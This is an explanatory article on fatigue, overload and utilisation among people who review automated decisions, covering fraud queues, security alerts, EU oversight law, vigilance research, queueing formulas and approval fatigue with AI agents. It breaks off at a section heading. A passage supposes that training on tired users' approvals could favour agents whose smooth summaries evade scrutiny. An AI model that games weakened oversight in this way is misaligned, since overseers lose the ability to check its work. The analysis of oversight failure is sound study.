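# Fatigue and workload among people who review automated decisions: measurement and balancing

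## How people review automated decisions

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check some of a computer system's decisions. Banks use it for payments that look fraudulent, security teams for signs of an intrusion, social media companies for posts, insurers for claims and hospitals for medical images. More recently, it has been used with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and occasionally stop to ask permission. In each setting, the software processes the large volume of cases, and people are supposed to catch its errors.

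How well reviewers catch errors depends partly on their workload. Reviewers suffer fatigue, a decline in performance caused by earlier work and reversed by rest. They also face overload, when more work arrives than even a rested person could do properly in the time. Work records don't directly measure either condition, but an employer can use them to calculate three figures that might indicate fatigue: utilisation (the share of a reviewer's available time spent on cases), handling time (the time from opening a case to deciding it) and the escalation rate (the share of reviewed cases that a reviewer passes to a more senior person or a specialist). The usefulness of these figures depends on what happens to a case as it moves through the queue.

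### One alert, from score to outcome

A bank customer sends £1,800 to an account he has never paid before. A model compares the payment with his history and with known frauds and gives it a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank has set a threshold of 0.70. Payments that score lower go through without human review. The bank holds each payment that scores higher, attaches the system's proposed decision (refuse or release), and adds an alert to a reviewer's queue. The threshold determines how many of the system's errors reach a reviewer and how much work the reviewer has.

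Fraud teams call their reviewers analysts. When an analyst opens an alert, she sees the score, a few reasons for it and the customer's recent payments. The system proposes refusing the payment. She can approve the refusal, override it and release the money, or escalate the case to a senior colleague before opening the next alert.

A bank learns late about its reviewers' errors, and it learns more about errors in released payments than in refused ones. If a reviewer releases a fraudulent payment, the customer will probably complain, though perhaps only weeks later when he reads his statement. If she refuses a genuine payment, he may call the bank, or he may pay some other way and say nothing. If she refuses a fraudulent one, the bank may never get proof that she was right, because the fraud never went through.

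Other queues follow the same steps but differ in how long reviewers have, what harm a mistake does, and whether anyone notices it. A security analyst may have minutes to judge an odd login, and a miss can leave an intruder inside the network, where a quiet intrusion may never be discovered. Content moderators often have only seconds per item, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A mistake leaves a harmful post up or takes a harmless one down, and there is often no settled right answer because communities differ over what counts as toxic. An insurance reviewer usually has longer, but a mistake can deny a claimant money the insurer owes, and it may surface only if the claimant appeals. The person reviewing an AI agent's permission prompt is typically a user in the middle of other work. A careless approval can permanently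 delete files, and the damage is sometimes obvious at once and sometimes goes unnoticed.

### Before the decision takes effect, or after

The bank's analyst reviews a payment before the money leaves the account. The EDPS regards this kind of review as the most consequential, because the person can still step in before the system's output does harm. But a customer is waiting for every held payment, so a backlog either delays customers or pushes the analyst to work faster.

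Review after a decision takes two main forms. In one, an organisation checks a sample of past decisions. Sampling suits very large volumes, and the checks can wait. But the harm may already have happened, as the EDPS points out, and people whose cases are not sampled may be left with errors that no one notices. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In the other form, the affected person asks for a review. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from a European research project, calls for the reviewer to reassess all the relevant data, including any new information the person supplies. Such a case is likely to take longer than an ordinary alert, which matters when one team handles both.

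An automated decision can affect someone before a person reviews it. Holding a payment for review already affects the customer, whose rent may now be late. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly notes that when software picks out people for arrest, officers may release a suspect after a human check, but the arrest has already taken place.

### The basic rates and the two kinds of error

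Suppose the bank's system handles 50,000 payments in a day and sends 1,000 of them to analysts. The referral rate, meaning the share of automated decisions sent to a person, is then 2%. Some papers call this the escalation rate, which can be confused with the share of reviewed cases that analysts pass upwards. The table, whose numbers are invented, sorts the 1,000 reviewed cases by what the analysts did and whether the system's proposal was wrong.

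| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision wrong | 12 (misses) | 32 | 6 | 50 |
| Automated decision right | 888 | 38 (false alarms) | 24 | 950 |
| Total | 900 | 70 | 30 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the automated decision is wrong, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A miss is a wrong decision that the reviewer lets through, and the 12 misses make up 24% of the wrong decisions. A false alarm is a correct decision that the reviewer rejects, and the 38 false alarms make up 4% of the correct decisions. The bottom row shows an approval rate of 90%, an override rate of 7% and an escalation rate of 3%.

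Fraud teams use some of these terms differently. For them, a false positive is a genuine payment that the system flags as fraud. In the table, a proposal to refuse that payment is a wrong automated decision, and it becomes a miss only if the analyst approves it. A miss also occurs when the analyst approves the system's proposal to release a fraudulent payment. The table gives both kinds of miss equal weight, though the bank and its customer probably would not.

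These analysts override nearly two thirds of the wrong decisions outright and reject only one correct decision in 25, but 38 of their 70 overrides are mistakes because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. Without any review, the bank would have acted on 50 wrong decisions. With review, even if the senior colleagues settle all 30 escalated cases correctly, the bank still acts on 50, made up of 12 misses and 38 false alarms. The review was worth its cost only if the errors it removed were worse than the errors it added. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions, and a full day of diligent review in this queue might not do that.

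The bank can fill in the bottom row from its own records the same evening. The two rows above it require someone to find out whether each payment was fraudulent, and for many refused payments nobody does. The table omits the 49,000 payments that no analyst saw, including any that were fraudulent.

### What European law asks of the check

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal effects or a significant adverse effect on a person. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's summary, lists the only three exceptions: a contract, a legal provision, or the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards. GDPR-Text notes that the regulation's Recital 71 mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as a purpose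 for which a law might permit automated decisions. Article 22 more plausibly applies to a frozen account than to a single refused card payment, which may not be significant enough.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, states in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Workload therefore matters legally, because if reviewers have so little time that they approve whatever appears, the organisation may be making solely automated decisions under the law even though it employs people to review them.

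The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires more, but only of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine proposes. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between provider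 and deployer as asymmetric. This division matters for workload because the provider writes the software, while the deployer decides how many analysts use it and how many alerts each one gets.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

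Article 14 would not normally apply to the bank's fraud queue either. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply that exception where fraud detection is the system's main intended use, and they also leave the management of health insurance claims outside the high-risk class. These boundaries could still change because the guidelines are a draft. Annex III does, however, cover AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to individual behaviour. The high-risk rules could therefore apply to an AI tool that monitors the bank's analysts for signs of fatigue or directs alerts away from slower analysts, even if they do not apply to the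 bank's fraud detector.

### What organisations wrongly assume about overseers

The EDPS paper describes twelve assumptions about human oversight as mistaken. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. The second is a problem for any queue with a threshold. If a new kind of fraud scores 0.20, below the threshold, the bank's analyst never sees it, however alert she is.

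Seven more assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgement unchanged, that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it, and that this person has real authority to decide. They also assume that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, that the reviewer can override the system in practice, that explanations of its output improve the check, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment on explanations in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

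The last three are about the overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments, failed on the last point. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece about American public agencies, Spatola (2026) expects routine acceptance to replace scrutiny wherever time is short and productivity targets dominate.

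The paper's closest example of a workload problem comes from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could override the result. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Because these problems occurred together, the case cannot show how much harm the workload did. Most of the paper's other examples are known failures that the EDPS chose to illustrate a point, so they show that each assumption can fail but give little idea of how often.

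The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and fitting intentions. Time is not one of these conditions, although an analyst with ten seconds per alert can hardly use the information she has. The EDPS includes time later, among the measures it recommends to employers.

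### No limit on workload

None of these texts limits a reviewer's workload. Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases and no minimum time for each. Its only numerical requirement for reviewers is that at least two people separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. This requirement does not apply in policing and border control if it is considered disproportionate under the law. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Under the AEPD's guidance on Article 22, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which implies some amount of time, but the guidance does not specify how much.

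The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closest to setting a workload standard. It asks employers to give reviewers "sufficient time" and observes that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. But it gives no figure and says it does not intend to interpret the law. It also sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight works. Until those exist, a bank that wants to justify a workload of forty alerts an hour has to rely on data from its own reviews.

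## Fatigue and the other reasons reviewers miss errors

Suppose the bank's records show that its analysts miss more wrong decisions at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning. The analysts may be tired, but the afternoon queue may also be longer, or it may contain so few wrong decisions that they have stopped expecting any. Either of these differences in the queue could raise even a well-rested analyst's miss rate.

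A drop in performance counts as fatigue only if earlier work caused it and rest reverses it. An analyst who is equally careless at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. shows no drop. If she does worse at 4 p.m. because the afternoon payments are harder to judge, her earlier work didn't cause the drop. The definition also leaves out how she feels, since she can be exhausted and still catch as many errors as before.

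A bank would have convincing evidence of fatigue if, over several months, an analyst caught 90% of wrong decisions in the first hour of her shift and 70% in the fourth, on payments that were equally hard to judge, but 88% in the hour after her lunch break. The recovery after lunch matters because a decline during the morning can have other causes.

### Too much work for anyone

Reviewers can be overloaded before they are tired. If a proper check takes two minutes and forty alerts arrive in an hour, the analyst has eighty minutes of work to fit into sixty. She can check thirty alerts properly and leave ten, or give each one ninety seconds, however well rested she is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, treats the gap between the speed of agents and the speed of human review as a principal cause of failed oversight. It lists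 automation bias, "decision fatigue" from repeated approval requests and loss of skill as separate ways in which scrutiny then weakens. Scrutiny can weaken unnoticed long before reviewers miss a particular failure.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from monitoring tasks, in which people watch for occasional signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes experiments from the 1960s in which Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could show a signal at any moment. Over several hours performance declined little or not at all, but it was far from perfect throughout. Performance that is low but steady suggests overload more than fatigue. However, when Jerison had people watch three displays, their performance fell from the first signal onward, so performance does not always stay steady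 on a demanding task.

Pace has a clearer effect. When events came faster, people detected fewer signals and took longer to detect them, even when the share of events that were signals stayed the same. This suggests giving each reviewer fewer cases or more time for each. A break can make overload worse if alerts keep arriving while the analyst is away.

### Long watches

The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring, is the hardest of the rival causes to separate from fatigue. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

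Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment that Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in every twenty minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first thirty minutes and stayed low. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10%, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Later studies with other tasks found that at least half of the eventual loss came within the first fifteen minutes.

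People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. Mackworth's decline looks like a form of fatigue by the definition above, because watching caused it and rest reversed it. But performance also improved without rest in another group, who watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message that came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but the message raised it sharply. Telling a different group in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then, made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, attributes the improvement to the interruption and to feedback on performance, and reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect. A telephone call would probably help an analyst less at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

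Psychologists disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence she needs before she objects, called her criterion. If *H* is the share of wrong decisions she catches and *F* is the share of correct decisions she rejects, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Take an analyst who at first catches 80% of wrong decisions and rejects 10% of correct ones. Her *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. An hour later she catches only 68%, but she also rejects only 5% of correct decisions. Her *d′* is now 0.47 + 1.64, or 2.11, which is practically unchanged. She can tell good payments from bad as well as before and has simply become more reluctant to object. If her false alarms had stayed at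 10% while her catches fell to 68%, her *d′* would have dropped to 1.75, a real loss of ability.

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to falling sensitivity. The disagreement has not been fully resolved. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports the criterion explanation, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are, and limits losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop attending for stretches. They report nothing during those stretches, so their catches and false alarms both fall, a pattern that is difficult to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. An analyst who has lost sensitivity probably needs a break, but a break may not change the behavior of one who has adjusted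 to a low base rate.

These experiments apply only partly to a queue of alerts. Mackworth's signal vanished within a second, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays until the reader moves on. An analyst whose attention lapses can likewise look at the payment again. A person watching an AI agent work in real time is closer to Mackworth's observers.

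### Rare errors

People can also miss errors because errors are rare, even when they haven't been reviewing for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that there was nothing to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a more extreme result from a game in which players searched for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

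*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that training does not remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport security officers. There is little reason to expect rest to remove it either, since a reviewer who has learned that errors are rare will still know that after a break. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than people who practised with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the later test.

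Other remedies have mostly failed too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and other colleagues made to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised detection, and these also increased false alarms. In the bank's queue of 50 wrong and 950 correct decisions, a remedy that raised the catch rate by ten percentage points and the false alarm rate by two would catch five more wrong decisions and reject 19 more correct ones. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

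A recent experiment suggests that rarity and inattention are hard to separate as reasons for missing targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several of the analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, the rarity of the target often explained little more.

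Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything. The models that left out rarity usually did only slightly better than those that included it, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier work. They also used simple letters, which people often spotted even while their minds wandered. A hidden weapon or a disguised fraud might need more attention. If the result holds for real cases, telling analysts the base rate will help less than giving them work that keeps their attention.

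### Trusting the system, and losing the skill to check it

Automation bias comes from the machine's proposal. The reviewer sees "refuse" before she has formed a view of the payment, gives the proposal too much weight and searches less carefully for evidence against it. The antidepressant experiment with 220 clinicians, described earlier, is an example. It compared kinds of advice, and its result can be explained without assuming that the clinicians were tired from a long shift.

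Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on this bias and on complacency, which means failing to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Someone approving an agent's actions while writing a report is already in that position after two minutes. Overload can therefore lead to complacency, but reducing the workload would not necessarily stop an analyst from deferring to a confident score. A more direct remedy is to have her record her own decision before she sees the system's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose this, among other measures, because people agree with an AI system more often when they see its answer first.

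Loss of skill takes much longer to develop. An analyst who spends two years approving a model's proposals gets little practice at investigating a payment from scratch, and when the model fails she may no longer recognise the failure. In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less practice its operators get at handling its failures. The remedy is regular work without the system. A holiday would not help and might make the problem slightly worse.

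The experimental support is weaker here than for the other causes. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of "deskilling" and of weaker vigilance after sustained AI use, but give no figures for how much skill people lost or how quickly. The most specific measurement they mention is early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which involved neither reviewing decisions nor counting missed errors. A direct test would have well-rested analysts judge the same kind of payments unaided, once before they start using the system and again a year later.

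### The fiftieth prompt

A programmer might use an AI agent that asks permission before it runs each command. After twenty minutes, he has approved 49 prompts that all look the same, and he approves the fiftieth within a second, without reading it.

Many people would call this fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Security teams speak of "alert fatigue", which SC Media UK describes as gradual desensitisation, often after people realise that many of the notifications are false alarms. A person can have either kind without being tired. A vigilance decrement can appear within twenty minutes, but the programmer has been approving a command about every 24 seconds rather than keeping a silent watch.

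He could also be behaving sensibly. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds, one command in a thousand is harmful, he would notice 80% of harmful commands if he read them, and the harm takes an hour to repair. Reading each prompt then saves him an average of 0.8 × 0.001 × 3,600 seconds, or just under three seconds, which is less than the ten it takes, so he is right not to read. If a harmful command would destroy a forty-hour week's work, reading saves him about 115 seconds per prompt, and skipping it is a serious mistake.

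The weak point in his defence is the figure of one in a thousand. Even if all 49 earlier commands were harmless, the true rate of harmful commands could be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, reading would save nearly three minutes per prompt even if the damage took only an hour to repair. And if he stopped reading at the tenth prompt, he doesn't know that the other 39 commands were harmless, only that nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

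Habit is a third explanation. The reviewer has clicked the same button in the same window so often that he no longer makes a decision. The record of approvals looks the same in all three cases, but changing something before the next prompt might reveal which explanation is right. The predictions below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| Change before the next prompt | If he is fatigued | If it is habit | If he is responding to a low base rate |
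|---|---|---|---|
| He takes a half-hour break | He reads again | He probably still clicks | He still clicks |
| The prompt looks different but the risk is the same | He still skims | He stops and reads | He still clicks |
| He learns that one command in ten is now harmful | He tries to read but misses things | He may go on clicking for a while | He reads |

A break can also interrupt a habit, so the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. In this example, I think habit is the more likely cause, helped by a reasonable but untested belief that the commands are safe. If so, better rest would achieve little, and changing the prompts is more promising. If the fifty commands are identical, one approval could cover them all, and if they differ in a way that matters, the prompt should show the programmer that difference first. An experiment in which 1,053 people approved agent commands, covered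 under seeded cases below, is closer to his situation than the studies using clocks or luggage.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents damages the abilities needed to supervise them. This is a stronger claim than that people sometimes approve without reading.

Developers can't list in advance everything an agent might do, and thorough testing of long sequences of actions is too expensive for most organisations, so someone has to judge the actions while the agent runs. That person is usually the user, who has his own work to do and can't read the agent's plans, tool calls and reasoning as fast as they appear, so he relies on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it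 passes its tests. Since the agent rarely needs the user's help, he also loses track of the work and, over time, loses the skill to judge it.

When training a system, developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that it did well. If tired or detached users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such agents would be harder to check, their users would check less, and the approvals would become even less informative.

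Mitchell and colleagues present a position paper with a list of remedies, and none of this rests on their own measurements. They call the feedback loop "potential" and have not observed an agent changing as its reviewers tired. The evidence they cite about shortcuts is more direct than that about lasting damage, which relies on self-reports and on studies of people using AI for their own work. Those studies apply better to the programmer, who is both user and reviewer, than to a fraud analyst who only reviews.

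They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their first reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a plan unfolds. Their second is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but neither shows that it will fail. Only studies that follow the same reviewers for months could show that.

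The slogan also combines problems that last for very different lengths of time. Reviewers who are inattentive one afternoon may have recovered by the next morning, but they will not regain lost expertise that quickly. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and rotation for fatigue, and regular unaided work to maintain skill. An organisation that accepted the slogan but introduced only breaks would still lose expertise.

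### What reviewers report about themselves

One way to find out whether reviewers are tired is to survey them. In the best known recent survey, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States for Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced it, and that people overseeing several agents or using several tools were most at risk.

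UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, adds that workers with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue than others, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. These figures suggest a problem worth investigating, but they can't show that oversight tires people. The definition of brain fry combines fatigue with overload ("beyond one's cognitive capacity"), and the two need different remedies. People who were already struggling may also make more errors and be more likely to report brain fry. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, marketing had the highest rate, at 26%, compared with 18% in software development, but marketing staff are not mainly employed to check automated decisions.

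Surveys of security staff have a similar difficulty. SC Media UK cites a 2025 survey of managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems, in which 56% said that incoming messages exhausted them daily or weekly, but this figure doesn't measure whether they missed more attacks as a result. *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, by the security software company Vectra AI, attributes alert fatigue to false positives, scattered tools, manual sorting, growing volumes and staff shortages, and doesn't mention long hours in that list. Most of these causes create overload, and false positives also teach analysts to expect no real threat.

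Standard workload questionnaires are more carefully designed, but they don't measure fatigue directly. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. An analyst who gives ratings of 80, 10, 85, 75, 60 and 50, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher means a heavier load or a worse performance, has an unweighted average of 60. She might give the same ratings after her first half-hour, when she is fresh and the queue is overflowing. Ratings that rose through the day while the work stayed the same, then fell after a break, would be better evidence of fatigue, though they would still show only how the work felt to her.

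An analyst's rating of her own performance is the least reliable part for this purpose, because she can't report an error she didn't notice when she approved a fraudulent refusal or release. Dewis and colleagues got more from self-report by asking a narrow question seconds after a search and comparing the answer with whether the person had found the target. Even so, they suspect that the repeated questions kept people's minds on the task, and that the true rate of mind wandering was higher than they recorded.

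## Reviewer utilisation

A bank can work out how busy its analysts are without asking them. Utilisation requires only the number of cases, the average handling time and the staff rota:

utilisation = (cases arriving per hour × mean handling time in minutes) ÷ (reviewers × available minutes per hour)

Suppose ten analysts share one queue, a case takes six minutes on average, and 70 cases arrive each hour. The cases require 420 minutes of work each hour and the analysts have 600 minutes between them, so utilisation is 70%.

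With 120 cases an hour, the formula gives 120%, or 72 minutes of work for each hour available. The backlog then grows by twenty cases an hour unless the analysts hurry or leave some cases unreviewed. Some employers instead divide the minutes their analysts logged by the minutes available. That figure never exceeds 100%, so it can be the same for a team that is just keeping up and one that is far behind. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper on security teams that the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. If a team is always busy but investigates only half its alerts, its utilisation is 100% by logged minutes and about 200% by the formula.

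### What counts as available time

The ten analysts together receive 70 cases an hour, so in an eight-hour shift they receive 560 cases, or 3,360 minutes of work. The bank pays each analyst for 480 minutes, including 60 minutes of breaks, 30 of meetings and 30 of training. Their utilisation depends on which of those minutes the bank counts as available for work.

| Time counted as available | Minutes per analyst | Utilisation |
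|---|---|---|
| The whole paid shift | 480 | 70% |
| The shift without breaks | 420 | 80% |
| The shift without breaks, meetings and training | 360 | 93% |

The last row is the best guide to the queue, because an analyst in a meeting cannot open an alert, but it is a worse guide to fatigue. If the bank cancelled every break, each analyst would have 420 available minutes, and utilisation would fall from 93% to 80% even though the analysts would be doing the same work with less rest. A bank worried about fatigue should therefore record breaks separately.

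The choice also affects how many people an employer thinks it needs. The SANS Institute calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. That is 100% utilisation of their paid shifts. If each analyst had only 360 minutes available per shift, the same alerts would take 125 analysts at 100% utilisation and 179 at 70%.

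Handling time also leaves out some work. Analysts answer colleagues' questions, read bulletins about new kinds of fraud and sometimes return to cases they have closed, so an analyst at 80% utilisation may have no idle time.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Cases arrive unevenly, so a team needs spare time to recover from a burst. At 70% utilisation, the ten analysts can handle 30 more cases an hour than arrive, so they clear a burst of 15 extra alerts in about half an hour. At 95%, they can handle only five more than arrive, so the same burst takes about three hours to clear, and another may well come before they finish.

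Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, turns this into a formula. In the standard model, cases arrive at random, handling times vary around their average, and whoever is free takes the case that has waited longest. The mean wait before an analyst opens a case is

mean wait = *P* × *h* ÷ (*n* × (1 − *u*))

where *n* is the number of analysts, *h* the mean handling time, *u* the utilisation and *P* the chance that a new case finds every analyst busy. As utilisation approaches 100%, 1 − *u* approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A standard result called the Erlang C formula supplies *P*. For ten analysts and six-minute cases, the model gives these waits:

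| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 22% | 0.4 minutes |
| 80 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 98 | 98% | 93% | 28 minutes |

Ten extra cases an hour add less than a minute to the wait when the team starts at 70% utilisation, but three extra add 18 minutes when it starts at 95%. The longer wait is probably an annoyance for a customer with a held payment, but it can be serious for a security team. The SANS Institute cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of 48 minutes to move on from the first machine they enter. A 28-minute wait would use up more than half of that time before anyone looked at the alert.

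These are long-run averages. A team that starts every morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits than those in the last two rows, because when reviewers are that close to capacity, the queue takes more than one shift to reach its full length. Waits are longer when arrivals are more uneven than random ones, as can happen when one criminal group tries hundreds of accounts in an afternoon.

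These results cover only delay. In the model, analysts take six minutes on average however long the queue is, and their mistakes are left out. Customers who wait ten minutes at a bank running at 95% utilisation could get careful decisions, while those served immediately at a bank running at 70% get careless ones.

### Where the 70% rule comes from

Researchers who study drone operators often claim that high utilisation worsens performance as well as delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that several studies have shown significantly worse performance in operators busy more than 70% of the time. If this held for reviewers, a bank could simply keep its analysts below that level.

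The evidence is narrower than the claim. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, describe three studies that support it. In 1978 Schmidt used simulations of air traffic control to estimate how much traffic a controller could handle, and found that the average task delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did much worse when utilisation was above 70%. In 2010 Cummings and other colleagues reported a similar result for people controlling several drones with the help of planning software.

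According to Lee and colleagues, Schmidt's result is about delay, and the queueing model predicts something similar. For one person working alone, the mean wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) handling times, or 1.9 handling times at 65%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The wait rises faster as utilisation increases, with no threshold at 70%. The wait also depends heavily on how many people share the queue. At 70%, a six-minute case would wait 14 minutes on average for a lone analyst, compared with 0.4 minutes for the team of ten. A limit that makes sense for one air traffic controller may therefore be needlessly strict for a fraud team.

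The missile and drone studies measured performance more broadly, but in such tasks a late decision is often a failure in itself. Cummings and Mitchell show how much waiting can reduce the number of drones one person can control. If a drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs one minute of attention, then in the simplest model one person can control 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten, such drones. If each drone also waits two minutes before the operator gets to it, the number falls to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, or four. When Cummings and Mitchell included waits for their own simulated drones, the predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention.

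The time before an operator notices a problem doesn't count towards utilisation, because the operator isn't yet busy with it. This delay seems to grow as people get busier. In an experiment reported in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that higher utilisation went with longer delays, and their simulation matched the results better once they included this relationship. Busy people may therefore cause more delay than the queueing model predicts, at least when they have to notice for themselves that something needs attention. This doesn't show that they judge each case less accurately.

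### Errors in a simulated air traffic task

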